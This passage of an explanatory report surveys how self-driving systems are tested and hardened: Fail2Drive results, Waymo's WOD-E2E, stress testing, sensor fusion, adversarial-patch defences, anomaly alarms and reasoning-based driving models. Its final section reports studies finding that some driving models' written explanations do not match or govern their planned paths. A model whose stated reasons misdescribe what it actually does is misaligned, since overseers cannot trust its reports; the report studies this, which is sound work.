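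The same idea works for planners, as in Wan's test with cardboard boxes outside the car's lane. Testers can also predict the direction of an effect. For example, a car should drive no faster in heavy rain than on the same road when dry. It is hard to choose changes whose effect is certain, because a cone beside the road is irrelevant in some places and marks roadworks in others.

### Fail2Drive

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) extended this kind of comparison to complete drives. The benchmark has 100 pairs of short routes, averaging 219 m, in a large town in the CARLA simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic. One contains a standard CARLA situation or an ordinary stretch of road, and the other adds a single change that was absent from the models' training. The changes fall into 17 scenario classes, including animals crossing the road, badly parked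 cars, obscured stop signs and a wall across the street. The tests are closed-loop, meaning that a model's steering affects what it encounters next.

Seven learned models drove every route three times. A drive succeeds if the car finishes without a collision or another serious violation. For each model, the researchers calculated how much of its success the changes removed:

relative drop = (success on familiar routes − success on changed routes) / success on familiar routes

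SimLingo, a vision-language-action model (one built on a network trained on images and text), succeeded on 79.3% of the familiar routes and 55.0% of the changed ones. The drop of 24.3 percentage points is 30.6% of its success rate on the familiar routes.

| Model | What it receives | Success, familiar routes | Success, changed routes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
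| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact positions of objects | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |

The mean drop was 22.8%. A rule-based program with full access to the simulator's data succeeded on 95.3% of the changed routes, compared with 97.0% of the familiar ones. Because the researchers had extended that program to handle the new situations, its success shows only that the changed routes can be completed.

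A model with a small relative drop can still fail more often than one with a larger drop. Orion had the smallest drop but failed on more than half of the changed routes, while TransFuser++ had the highest success rate on those routes even though its relative drop was twice as large. Relative figures are also unreliable for weak models. On routes that required steering around something, UniAD's combined score (an average of its success rate and its driving score, which also gives credit for partial success) rose by 84% after the change, but only from about 7 to 13 out of 100. Gerstenecker and colleagues therefore examined individual situations only for the four strongest models: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0.

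All four models failed the wall test. The wall filled the road, and the right response was to stop and wait a minute until the simulator removed it. Combined scores fell from around 100 on the matching open road to zero. Four of the five walls showed a large photograph of a road, and SimLingo adjusted its path to follow the road in the picture. This resembles Rober's painted wall, but deception cannot be the whole explanation, because TransFuser++ has lidar, which records a flat surface whatever is printed on it, and PlanT 2.0 doesn't use images at all. The models also failed at the fifth wall, which showed only bricks.

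The four models seem not to have learned to stop for obstacles they could not go around. In their training data, the car could always get past an obstacle. When the researchers blocked the whole road with trucks, vans or hay bales, PlanT 2.0's combined score fell by 69.5%, even though it received the exact position of every object. TransFuser++ did best, with a fall of 26.7%. In one of its failures, it correctly detected a vehicle across the road but still planned to continue at full speed.

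People walking along the road caused similar trouble. The car had to follow them slowly or overtake with enough room, but SimLingo hit them in 87% of cases. Its written commentary often described a nonexistent car or cyclist ahead, presumably because it had learned to follow vehicles and had no phrase for following pedestrians.

At the construction sites, the researchers found shortcuts much like those they had found in PlanT 2.0 a year earlier. TransFuser++ scored 33 at a normal site and zero after they removed the main warning sign, even though the rest of the site still blocked its lane. PlanT 2.0 went from 100 to zero when they kept the sign but removed the cones. SimLingo's score also fell without the sign, but only from 76 to 56.

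The four models did even worse with unfamiliar obstacles, scoring between 11 and 23 when they had to steer around objects that CARLA's standard scenes do not use as obstacles. TransFuser++ drove at some objects that were clearly visible in its lidar data, without marking them with a bounding box. Many of the objects came from the same source as CARLA's own, so a different graphics style is unlikely to be the main reason for the low scores. The models had apparently learned to avoid certain objects rather than anything solid in their lane.

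The models coped well with some of the other changes. Three of the four drove as before when stop signs had stickers, snow or other markings on them. SimLingo's stop-sign violations rose from 6% to 33% of drives, but it still recognised the signs and broke the rule by stopping too far back. Most models also ignored irrelevant objects, such as a crowd on the pavement or a picture of a child on a bus stop. The exception was PlanT 2.0, which swerved around a mailbox on the centre line, roughly where a construction cone would stand.

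The models' learned slowing behaviour generally carried over to new objects, and their combined scores fell by only 7% on average in those scenes. Scores fell by 34% where they had to steer around something unfamiliar and by 54% where they needed a new kind of behaviour, such as waiting at a blocked road. Animals only partly fitted this pattern, as the two models that draw boxes around objects tended to react to deer and zebras, whose legs look a little like a pedestrian's, but to overlook pigs and crocodiles.

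Each scenario class has only about six pairs, so the results for any single class rest on few scenes, although a fall from 100 to zero is unlikely to be due to chance. It is less certain whether the results apply to real roads, and Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that they do. They argue that coping with changes in CARLA is necessary, but not sufficient, for coping with them in reality. Whether it is necessary is debatable, because a model trained on real roads might fail in CARLA merely because simulated images differ from its training data. All seven models were trained in the simulator, so the benchmark is better evidence about the usual research methods than about any car in service.

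### Rare situations from real roads

Recordings of real traffic avoid the problem of unrealistic images, but useful ones are hard to find. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides 4,021 recordings, each 20 seconds long, of unusual situations from Waymo's driving logs. The situations include animals, furniture and floodwater on the road, closed routes, and people directing traffic.

The researchers say that such situations make up less than 0.03% of driving, based on a sample of about 6.4 million miles. Automatic filters selected 6,888 of those miles, or 0.1%, and human reviewers kept roughly 30% of the selection. That leaves about 2,000 miles, or one in every 3,100. The figure depends on what the filters looked for. Many of them rely on labels from Waymo's own perception software, so objects the software never detected were less likely to enter the dataset. Waymo also searched the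 logs with a general-purpose AI model and chose some scenes by hand, which should have caught some of what the filters missed.

Scoring a model on these scenes is difficult because several responses may be good. If a scooter falls off the vehicle ahead, a driver could brake or move over. A common measure is the average distance between the model's path and the path the car actually took, which would penalise a model for braking if the car had moved over. Xu's group instead asked trained raters to choose three possible five-second paths for the critical moment in a scene and mark each out of 10. A path loses two points for being dangerous, illegal or slow to react, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. At least one path in every scene scores 6 or more.

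A model earns the score of a rated path if it stays close to that path three and five seconds ahead. At higher speeds, "close" means within 1 m sideways and 4 m lengthwise after three seconds, and a little under twice that after five. Beyond the limit, the score shrinks quickly:

score = path's rating × 0.1^(*d* − 1)

Here *d* is the model's distance from the rated path divided by the permitted distance. If a path is rated 10 and the limit is 1 m, a model that is 1.2 m to one side of it scores 10 × 0.1^0.2, or about 6.3. The highest of the model's scores on the three paths counts, and the minimum score is 4.

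Poutine, the best of the published methods described in the paper, averaged 7.99, and a much simpler one averaged 7.54. Among 19 entries, the new score agreed only loosely with the older distance measure. One model had one of the smallest distance errors but a much lower rating than most others. This supports using human ratings, but the minimum score of 4 may make the averages look better than they should. A model that turned right when every rated path turned left would still get 4 points. An average of 8 could come from a model that always does fairly well, or from one that is perfect in two-thirds of the scenes and badly wrong in the rest. The share of scenes with the minimum score would help distinguish these cases, making it more useful than the average for studying brittle failures.

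WOD-E2E is also an open-loop test, meaning that the model proposes one path but the test doesn't simulate what would happen if the car followed it. Simulating the cameras realistically would take too much computing power. The five-second path is long enough to judge a swerve around a scooter, but too short to show whether a car would keep waiting for a police officer who had been out of view for ten seconds.

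### Searching for failures

In adaptive stress testing, an algorithm searches for situations that cause a failure, so a person does not have to think of them or find them in recordings. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues developed the method in 2015 to test a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2018) applied it to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The algorithm controls what the car does not, such as the pedestrians' movements and the amount of sensor noise. It tries one sequence of events after another and learns which ones bring the car closer to a crash.

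The algorithm loses points for improbable events, because otherwise it would soon find crashes in which a pedestrian sprints under the wheels. If each step in a sequence has probability *p*, the algorithm searches for the sequence that ends in a crash and has the highest total of log *p*, which is the most probable crash. A crash that requires three mildly unusual steps with a probability of 0.1 each, or 0.001 together, therefore scores higher than one that requires a single event with a probability of 0.0001. Engineers still have to decide which crashes count, because some of the most probable ones may be impossible for any driver to avoid.

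Engineers can study the resulting failure and fix its cause, but they cannot infer from it how often the car would crash. To estimate a rate, they can make dangerous events more common in the simulator and then correct for the change. Suppose that another driver cuts in dangerously once in every 10,000 encounters, and the simulator raises this to one in 10. Each crash that follows such a cut-in should count as a thousandth of a crash. If 50 of these crashes occur in 10,000 simulated encounters, the estimated rate is 50 × 0.001 / 10,000, or one in 200,000. With cut-ins at their original frequency, the simulator would have needed about 10 million encounters to produce 50 crashes.

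Feng and colleagues (2023) made this approach practical for long drives in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. During most of a drive, nothing that another car could plausibly do would cause a crash, and training on so many uneventful moments makes it hard for an algorithm to learn from the few that matter. The researchers removed the uneventful moments from the training data. The simulated traffic then drove normally most of the time and made a dangerous move only when the result was likely to be informative. They tested a real automated car on closed tracks, with virtual vehicles added to what it sensed, and estimated that the method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. At that speed, a test track could be enough to measure a death rate, which would otherwise take hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

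To gain this speed, the method relies on a model of how people drive, so errors in the model affect its estimates. If dangerous cut-ins are twice as common as the model assumes, the estimated rate of crashes from them will be about half the true rate. Both methods can also test only the events that their designers let the algorithm control. An algorithm that can move cars and pedestrians will find new ways for them to collide with the car under test, but it won't test how the car responds to a chain hung across a driveway.

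### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

No list of tests can include every oddity, but testers can estimate how much is missing from theirs. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses the number of kinds of event that have occurred exactly once:

chance that the next event is of an unseen kind ≈ *N*₁ / *N*

*N* is the total number of events recorded so far, and *N*₁ is the number of kinds recorded only once. If an event's kind was recorded only once, that kind doesn't appear among the other events. The share of such events, *N*₁/*N*, is therefore a good guess at the chance that the next event will be of a new kind.

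Suppose a company's cars have recorded 2,000 unusual events, and engineers have sorted them into kinds. If 120 kinds have occurred exactly once, the chance that the next unusual event will be of a new kind is about 120 / 2,000, or 6%. If the fleet drives two million miles a week and has an unusual event every 5,000 miles, it will have 400 a week, about 24 of them of a new kind. This estimate doesn't depend on how many kinds have already been recorded, so a company with a catalogue of 900 kinds might still meet new ones every day.

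The estimate depends on how finely engineers sort the events. If they treat chains, ropes and cables across a driveway as one kind, fewer kinds will have occurred only once, and the estimate will fall even though the roads have not changed. The estimate also holds only if the next event comes from the same mix as the earlier ones, so a company that expands to a new city or onto freeways has to start counting again there. Events that the car failed to notice may be missing from the records.

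The figure includes harmless surprises as well as dangerous ones, and a car may handle many new situations correctly. It would still help outsiders judge a company's claim to have tested its cars on nearly everything they will meet, but no robotaxi company appears to publish the counts needed to calculate it.

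## What makes perception less brittle?

Several methods make perception less brittle in tests, but each tends to work best on the problems its designers targeted. Most also have a drawback, usually more computing time or lower accuracy in ordinary scenes.

### Different sensors

A second sensor helps most if it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose a camera system and a lidar-and-radar system each miss one obstacle in 10,000. If their misses are independent, both will miss only one obstacle in 100 million. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) therefore recommends keeping the two systems separate, so that either can drive the car alone. But if just 1% of the misses come from a cause that affects both systems, both will miss about one obstacle in a million.

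Low sun can blind a camera while radar keeps measuring distances. Rain and snow severely degrade both cameras and lidar, though radar still works well, according to *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025). *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which sets out the position of the sensor company Mobileye, argues that bad weather still causes different errors in the two sensors, making cameras miss real objects and lidar report objects that aren't there.

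That may be true of the sensors, but trained networks interpret their data, and those networks can share weaknesses. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) concludes from preliminary experiments that engineers cannot assume networks will make independent errors, even when the networks use different data. The experiments did not cover sensors as different as cameras and lidar, however. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes another problem, calibration faults, which misplace one sensor's data relative to another's even though each sensor appears to work normally.

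Extra sensors can help a great deal. In bad-weather tests reported in *RAF* (2026), adding lidar to a camera-and-radar detector raised its score from 41.5 to 66.4 out of 100. Adding a camera to lidar and radar helped in normal weather but sometimes made results worse in bad weather.

Engineers can also train a network to work without one of its sensors. *MambaFusion* (2026) randomly withheld sensor data during training, and its detector kept 85% of its score without cameras and 67% without lidar. In Xie's tests, which weren't identical, BEVFusion kept only 11% when its lidar covered only a wedge ahead of the car. Gains across a wider range of faults have been smaller. *DepthFusion* (2025) reports an average loss of 6.7 points on the corruptions in nuScenes-C, only slightly less than BEVFusion lost in Dong's tests.

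### The case for cameras alone

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and has never fitted lidar to the cars it sells. Supporters of this approach argue that because people drive using their eyes, a car should be able to drive using cameras and good enough software. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, also wrote in August 2025 that lidar and radar "reduce safety due to sensor contention", according to Electrek (2025). Sensor contention occurs when sensors give conflicting readings and the car's software has to choose which to use.

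Cost matters too. Contrary Research, which writes for investors, says Tesla is aiming for a total cost of $30,000 per Cybercab, and that Tesla's approach avoids the expense of making and updating detailed maps.

Disagreement between sensors is a real problem, as the mixed results from adding a camera in bad weather show. But a system can weigh its sensors according to the conditions. *SARFusion* (2026) describes a detector that chooses for each object whether to rely on the camera, the lidar or both. Removing a sensor also ends the disagreement, but the car then loses that sensor's data even when it would have been right.

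Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, accepts that cameras are a reasonable choice for roughly matching human drivers. But he says "weak sensing" makes safety level off too early for a driverless car that has to be much safer, according to TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can't support fully autonomous driving systems*. He described a Waymo car that got back to its depot after a branch caught in its wipers and blocked a camera.

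Musk has given pets at night as an example of what is hard to detect with cameras. When Tesla extended its Robotaxi hours in Austin from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m. in October 2026, he said the main problem it was trying to solve was how to avoid pets that are hard to see in the dark, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac". Lambert (2026), in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, points out that lidar supplies its own light and works as well at midnight as at noon. A kitten would still be a small target for lidar. With beams 5 cm apart at 30 m, as in the earlier example, about three would hit an animal 15 cm tall.

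Crash records can't settle the dispute yet. Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Fortune (2025) that a statistical comparison was impossible without comparable safety figures. TechRadar puts Tesla's driverless total at 380,000 miles in the service's first year. At the human injury-crash rate Waymo uses for comparison, people would have had only one or two such crashes over that distance, so even a perfect record would prove little.

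The physical argument for using several types of sensors is strong for darkness and glare, but much weaker for many of the publicly recorded failures, since Waymo's cars had cameras, lidar and radar when they hit chains and drove into work zones.

### Detecting occupied space

An occupancy network divides the space around the car into small cells and predicts which of them contain something. The planner can then avoid a filled cell without knowing whether it holds a sofa, a deer or a fallen branch. An object that a detector might miss because it fits none of the detector's fixed categories can therefore still appear in the planner's input.

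The cells in an occupancy grid are often too coarse for thin objects. The benchmark used in *Diffusion-Based Generative Models for 3D Occupancy Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2025) covers an area 80 m square and 6.4 m high with cells 40 cm across. A chain 1 cm thick fills about 0.05% of each cell it crosses. Cells 5 cm across would suit a chain better, but the grid would need about 330 million of them instead of 640,000. Using small cells only near the planned path would reduce that number.

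Networks are also poor at recognising that a cell holds something unfamiliar. *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested a method designed to do this. Given a randomly chosen familiar cell and a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, the method would rate the unfamiliar cell as the stranger of the two 65.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A car can respond to an unfamiliar object without detecting that it's unfamiliar, as long as it treats the space the object fills as occupied. But without other information about the object, the car has to brake for a plastic bag as it would for a concrete block. Occupancy doesn't help much with floodwater either, because flat water can look like road. The planner also has to use the occupancy information, and some learned models drive at obstacles plainly visible in their lidar data. No company or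 research group appears to have published how many collisions with chains, debris or animals this method prevents.

### Checks over time and against maps

Solid objects don't vanish, so when a detection suddenly disappears, the detector may have made a mistake. In *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a tracker estimates where each known object should be. If the ordinary detector misses one for three frames in a row, the software searches again with up to ten randomly varied versions of the detector. An attacker can't know in advance which versions will run, which makes it hard to design a sticker that fools them all.

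Wu's group put a printed patch on a stop sign on a private road and drove a camera towards it from 20 m away. Between 8 m and 4 m, the patch fooled the ordinary detector in every frame. With the extra check, the patch succeeded in about 6% of frames on average. In recordings from another organisation's vehicle, the improvement was smaller, with the attack's success rate falling from 76% to about 35%. The check adds 3% to the detector's running time when nothing is wrong and makes it about five times as long during an attack. Because the check looks for objects that disappear after being detected, it cannot help with a chain that the detector never found.

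A stored map provides another check, since it can show a stop sign that a sticker or a branch has hidden. However, *SceneEdited* (2025) warns that an outdated map can significantly degrade a driving system. With an outdated map, the software might correctly detect a faint line across a driveway but dismiss it as noise because the map shows an open entrance.

*RTMap* (2025) describes a system that compares what the car senses with its stored map, detects changes such as construction zones and removes outdated parts. But according to *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025), reliably detecting every local change is still an open problem. Some systems avoid outdated data by building the map as they drive, but these maps can flicker. In one example from *Stability Under Scrutiny* (2025), a lane divider briefly disappears from the map, and the planner is unable to determine whether to change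 lanes or go straight.

A cautious way to combine the map and the sensors is to let either one give the car a reason to stop, and to require stronger evidence before the car disregards that reason. The car would then obey a mapped stop sign that it can't see, and also stop for a chain that isn't on the map. The drawback would be some needless stops, for instance where a city has removed a sign that is still on the map.

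### Training on harder data

Song's results in simulated rain showed how much training on a known distortion can help, but it is harder to tell whether such gains carry over to unfamiliar ones. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) points out that many bad-weather tests use the same types of weather for training and testing. A detector could do well on such a test and still fail in a dust storm if its training didn't include any.

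Adversarial training goes further by searching for the most harmful change to each training example. It minimises the worst-case loss over a set of allowed changes:

min over *θ* of the average of [ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*) ]

Here *x* is a training image, *y* the correct answer and *θ* the network's settings. *S* is the set of allowed changes, such as any pattern inside a small square, and the loss *L* measures how wrong the network's answer is. For each image, an attack program looks for the change *δ* that raises the loss most. The training program then adjusts *θ* to reduce the loss on the altered image. If the attack takes ten steps, each round of training needs roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training, but the finished detector runs just as fast.

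*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes adversarial training as the most effective defence without a formal guarantee, but one that reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Wu's group measured both effects. They trained a detector on stop signs with adversarial patches and tested it against several attacks, including one from Eykholt's group. That attack's success rate fell from 70% to 15%, while the detector's score on ordinary images fell from 56.2 to 53.9.

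The protection did not carry over well to other objects. Patches on people worked 68% of the time, almost the same as before training, and one type of patch on cars worked 61% of the time, down from 91%. Wu's group had an interest in finding this because they were promoting a rival defence, but the result makes sense because the training covered only patches on stop signs.

The loss of accuracy on ordinary images can be much larger. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) describes networks that work out where a street photograph was taken, which a car can use to find its position. After three rounds of standard adversarial training, one network's accuracy on ordinary photographs had dropped by 9.5 percentage points. A gentler method raised its accuracy on attacked photographs from zero to 47.3% and lowered its accuracy on ordinary ones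 by 4.6 points. Standard training eventually exceeded 47.3% on attacked photographs, but by then the network's accuracy on ordinary ones had fallen by more than 14 points.

### Guarantees against stickers

A defence that stops existing attacks may fail against one designed to get around it. Certified defences avoid this problem because they come with a proof that no sticker up to a certain size can change the model's output. One of them, PatchCleanser, covers parts of the image with square masks that overlap so that at least one completely hides the sticker, wherever it is.

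The software runs the classifier once with each mask and accepts the answer if all the runs agree. If they disagree, it takes each masked image that gave a minority answer and tries a second mask in every possible position. An answer that came from the sticker should change when the second mask covers the sticker, so an answer that holds in every position probably came from the sign itself. If the classifier can read the clean sign correctly under every pair of masks, the procedure will give the right answer whatever the sticker looks like. The software can check this condition for each test image.

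Each check with 36 masks takes 666 runs, 36 with single masks and 630 with pairs. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, found that the guarantee covered only 4.8% of German traffic signs with a normally trained network. A mask in the middle of a speed-limit sign hides the digits, and a 30 sign then looks like an 80. Training the network on masked signs raised the share to 60.0%.

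With the defence running, this network classified 93.7% of clean signs correctly. A normally trained network with no defence classified 99.2% correctly, so the protected network made about eight times as many mistakes. The guarantee covers only a single square sticker no larger than 2.4% of the image, so it would not cover the attack by Eykholt's group, which used several stickers. Saxena's group tested only digital patches on pictures of individual signs.

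Masking defences run the detector many times per image, which is a serious obstacle in a moving car. Wu's group found that one such defence, ObjectSeeker, took 96.6 times as long as the detector alone. Their unprotected detector needed about 15 ms per image on a small onboard computer, so ObjectSeeker would take about 1.4 seconds. A car at 30 mph travels 19 m in that time.

Some certified methods guarantee only that the software will detect a harmful sticker, not that it will recover the correct answer. In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of guarantee to images that earlier methods could not cover, including some that the classifier gets wrong even without a sticker.

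### Alarms for unfamiliar input

An alarm for unfamiliar input does not have to identify an object, only to recognise that the network is out of its depth. The simplest kind uses the network's own confidence. For each pixel, the network computes a raw score *z* for every category it knows and converts these scores into probabilities:

*p*ₖ = e^(*z*ₖ) / (e^(*z*₁) + e^(*z*₂) + … + e^(*z*ₙ))

The alarm's score is 1 minus the largest of these probabilities. If the network gives "road" a probability of 98%, the score is 0.02 and the pixel seems familiar. If the largest probability is only 40%, the score is 0.60.

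Converting a network's raw scores to probabilities discards useful information. Raw scores of 10, 6 and 5 give the top category a probability of about 98%, but so do scores of 5, 1 and 0, because only the differences between scores affect the result. The second set may come from an object that is unlike anything the network was trained on but looks slightly more like road than like anything else. An alarm based on the largest raw score can distinguish the two cases.

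*Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (Rai, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) compared such alarms on recordings of obstacles on German roads. When each alarm was set to catch 95% of obstacle pixels, the one based on the largest probability also marked 56% of ordinary pixels. The one based on the largest raw score marked 36%, and the best method, which processes video, marked 6%. Using video does not by itself explain the low rate, since another video method marked 54%. But the method that marked 6% was poor at picking out whole objects, scoring 15 out of 100, compared with 44 for the alarm based on the largest raw score.

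Results also vary from one set of roads to another. One alarm in the comparison, RbA, marked 94% of ordinary pixels in these recordings but 8% in another German set. A company therefore can't assume that an alarm tuned in one place will work in another.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a good alarm is usually wrong if the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is anomalous, and an alarm catches 95% of anomalous scenes but also sounds in 5% of normal ones. A million scenes include 100 anomalous ones, and the alarm catches 95. It also sounds in 49,995 of the 999,900 normal scenes. Only 95 of its 50,090 alarms are right, or about 0.2%. In general:

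share of alarms that are right = *h* × *r* / (*h* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*))

Here *r* is the share of scenes that are anomalous, *h* the share of those that the alarm catches, and *f* the share of normal scenes in which it sounds. A car that checked ten scenes a second would get a false alarm every two seconds, on average. Under the braking rule set out earlier, a car should stop when the chance of a real obstacle is above about 2%, so an alarm that is right 0.2% of the time does not justify stopping. To be right half the time, the alarm could sound in no more than about one normal scene in 10,500.

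One remedy is to sound the alarm only after detections in several consecutive frames. If it takes three and their errors are independent, the alarm still catches 86% of anomalies but sounds in only 0.0125% of normal scenes, so about 41% of alarms are right. But frames a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene, and a puddle that causes one false detection will probably cause another. If each false detection has an 80% chance of recurring in the next frame, 3.2% of normal scenes still trigger the alarm, and only about 0.3% of alarms are right even if it catches as many anomalies as before.

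Experiments with repeated frames have produced similarly small gains. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) presents an alarm that monitors a lidar detector's internal signals and sounds when the detector has probably missed something in a corridor up to 50 m ahead. The detector missed something in 15% of frames. When the alarm was set to catch 95% of those frames, it also sounded in 82% of the frames without a miss if it used one frame at a time, and in 76% if it used four. With four frames, about 18% of its alarms would be right, only slightly more than the 15% for an alarm that sounded in every frame.

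Taking a vote over more checks doesn't always help, either. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tested an alarm that sounds when a vision-language-action model's stated reasoning doesn't match its planned path. When the alarm required mismatches in two of the last three checks, it caught 76% of real mismatches, and 54% of its alarms were right. Requiring three of the last five lowered these figures to 68% and 47%, though the test had only 25 mismatches, so the difference may be due to chance.

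A more promising remedy is to ignore anything that can't affect the drive. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) argues that an alarm for every unfamiliar feature is too pessimistic, because it doesn't separate the features that matter to the task from those that don't. An unusual shopfront could set it off as easily as a mattress in the lane. Suppose that all the real anomalies are on the car's planned path, but only one false alarm in 50 concerns something there. Ignoring everything off the path would then cut the 49,995 false alarms to about 1,000, and nearly 9% of the remaining alarms would be right, enough to justify braking under the 2% rule.

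Engineers have to define relevance narrowly for this to work. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) compared alarms for wrong predictions about other road users and found that an alarm based on the worst those road users could physically do went off far too often. But a narrow definition can exclude things that matter. A police officer at the kerb or a school bus on the other side of the road can be a reason to stop, even though neither is in the car's path.

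## Can reasoning models and simulated practice supply the missing judgement?

Even with better sensors, Waymo's car would have needed judgement to recognise that a police officer's order to stop still applied while the officer was out of sight. Developers hope to get that kind of judgement from models that have already learned about floods, road closures and police officers from text and images on the web, and from practice on rare events in a simulator.

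### From images to a path

In *EMMA*, Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024) at Waymo turned driving into a text task by adapting a small version of Google's Gemini model. The model takes in images from cameras all round the car, a route instruction such as "turn left", and the car's recent positions written as numbers. It outputs text listing the coordinates of points for the car to drive through over the next few seconds. For instance, "9.0, 0.2" would mean a point 9 m ahead and 20 cm to one side.

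The model can also write out its reasons by describing the scene, the important objects and what they are doing, and stating a decision such as keeping to a low speed. On Waymo's own data, this improved planning by 6.7%. Naming the important objects and the decision together improved it by 5.7%. Describing the weather and the road had no effect. Whether the model wrote its reasons before or after the path made no significant difference. Reasons written afterwards can't influence the path, so most of the benefit probably came from learning to produce them during training.

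EMMA was a research model. It could not use lidar or radar, and it needed more computing power than conventional systems.

NVIDIA, which makes chips and software for cars, published a faster design in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). The model takes in images from two front cameras and the car's recent motion, then writes a short explanation of what to do and why. A separate decoder turns all of this into a path. It starts with 64 random pairs of numbers, one pair for each tenth of a second. Each pair consists of an acceleration and a curvature, which is how sharply the car should turn. The decoder then adjusts the numbers in five to ten steps:

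new controls = old controls + step size × *v*(old controls, images and motion, reasons)

Here *v* is a network that has learned which way to move the numbers to make them resemble a human driver's. The software computes the path from the final accelerations and curvatures, which keeps the path within what a car can physically do.

### What written reasons add

NVIDIA compared versions of its model that wrote reasons with versions that produced only a path.

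| Measure | Path only | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the human driver's path, ordinary scenes | 0.834 m | 0.794 m |
| Distance from the human driver's path, hard scenes | 0.994 m | 0.868 m |
| Simulated drives that left the road | 17% (±3) | 11% (±2) |
| Simulated drives with a close encounter | 4% (±3) | 3% (±2) |
| Time to compute a path | 29 ms | 99 ms |

The gain was larger in the hard scenes (12%) than in the ordinary ones (5%), as one would expect if reasoning helps with rare situations. But the model achieved about half of the gain in hard scenes when it wrote only a label for its manoeuvre. The distances also make the model look more accurate than it would be in practice, because they use the closest of six proposed paths, and a car can follow only one. In another of NVIDIA's tests, the model's most likely path was about 2 m from the human driver's.

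The simulator results come from 75 scenarios, so the improvement in staying on the road amounts to roughly 8 failures instead of 13. The difference in close encounters could easily be due to chance. Other road users followed their recorded paths whatever the car did, so the test could not show how they would have reacted to it.

The model spends the extra 70 ms writing about 40 tokens (short pieces of text), and a car at 30 mph travels less than a metre in that time. If the explanation were ten times as long, the car would travel about 9 m. Yu and colleagues consider the conflict between slow deliberation and split-second control unresolved, and *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also describes long written reasoning as too slow for real-time driving. To limit the delay, NVIDIA keeps the explanation to a sentence or two and runs the model on a powerful graphics card.

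### Do the stated reasons govern the driving?

A model's explanation can sound right and have little to do with the path it plans. When NVIDIA rewarded a model only for good explanations, their average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the share of cases in which the planned path matched the stated manoeuvre fell from 62% to 53%. When NVIDIA also rewarded the model for making the two match, that share rose to 85% and the paths became more accurate.

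Even a perfect match would not prove that the reasons caused the path, since both could come from the same images. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this by rewriting the models' reasons and leaving the images alone. They might change "nudge left" to "nudge right", for example. Any change of wording can shift the path a little, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

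effect of meaning = shift after changing the meaning − shift after rewording

For Alpamayo-1.5, NVIDIA's 2026 successor to Alpamayo-R1, reversing the stated decision shifted the path by an extra 0.64 m on average, while blanking the cameras shifted it by 3.28 m. For another model, ORION, reversing the decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it. A small effect isn't necessarily a fault, because a good driver would ignore a false statement that contradicted what was in plain view.

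Alpamayo-1.5's unaltered text described a move left or right in 155 scenes, but the model's path ended on the stated side in only 71 of them, about what a coin toss would produce. This is harder to excuse than the results with altered text, though some of the mismatches may be harmless, since a small nudge to the left on a road that bends right could still end on the right. A third model, AutoVLA, produced paths that matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes, yet it responded more to deleting its reasons than to changing their meaning. Its explanations therefore predict its steering fairly well but have little influence on it.

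VLADriveBench, a simulator study cited in *Drive the Thoughts*, had a more favourable result. It found that Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning did shape its actions, though ORION's did not. It compared the stated intention to speed up or slow down with what the car did. The two studies could both be right if the text affects the car's speed more than its steering.

The models' reasons can also be wrong. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models which objects in a scene affected the car. For example, a green light is a reason to proceed, a pedestrian waiting at the kerb could become a reason to stop, and a car parked off to the side is irrelevant. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than the score of about 46% expected from guessing. An AI model drafted the scene descriptions behind the questions, and human reviewers corrected 46%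 of those descriptions, so some errors may remain.

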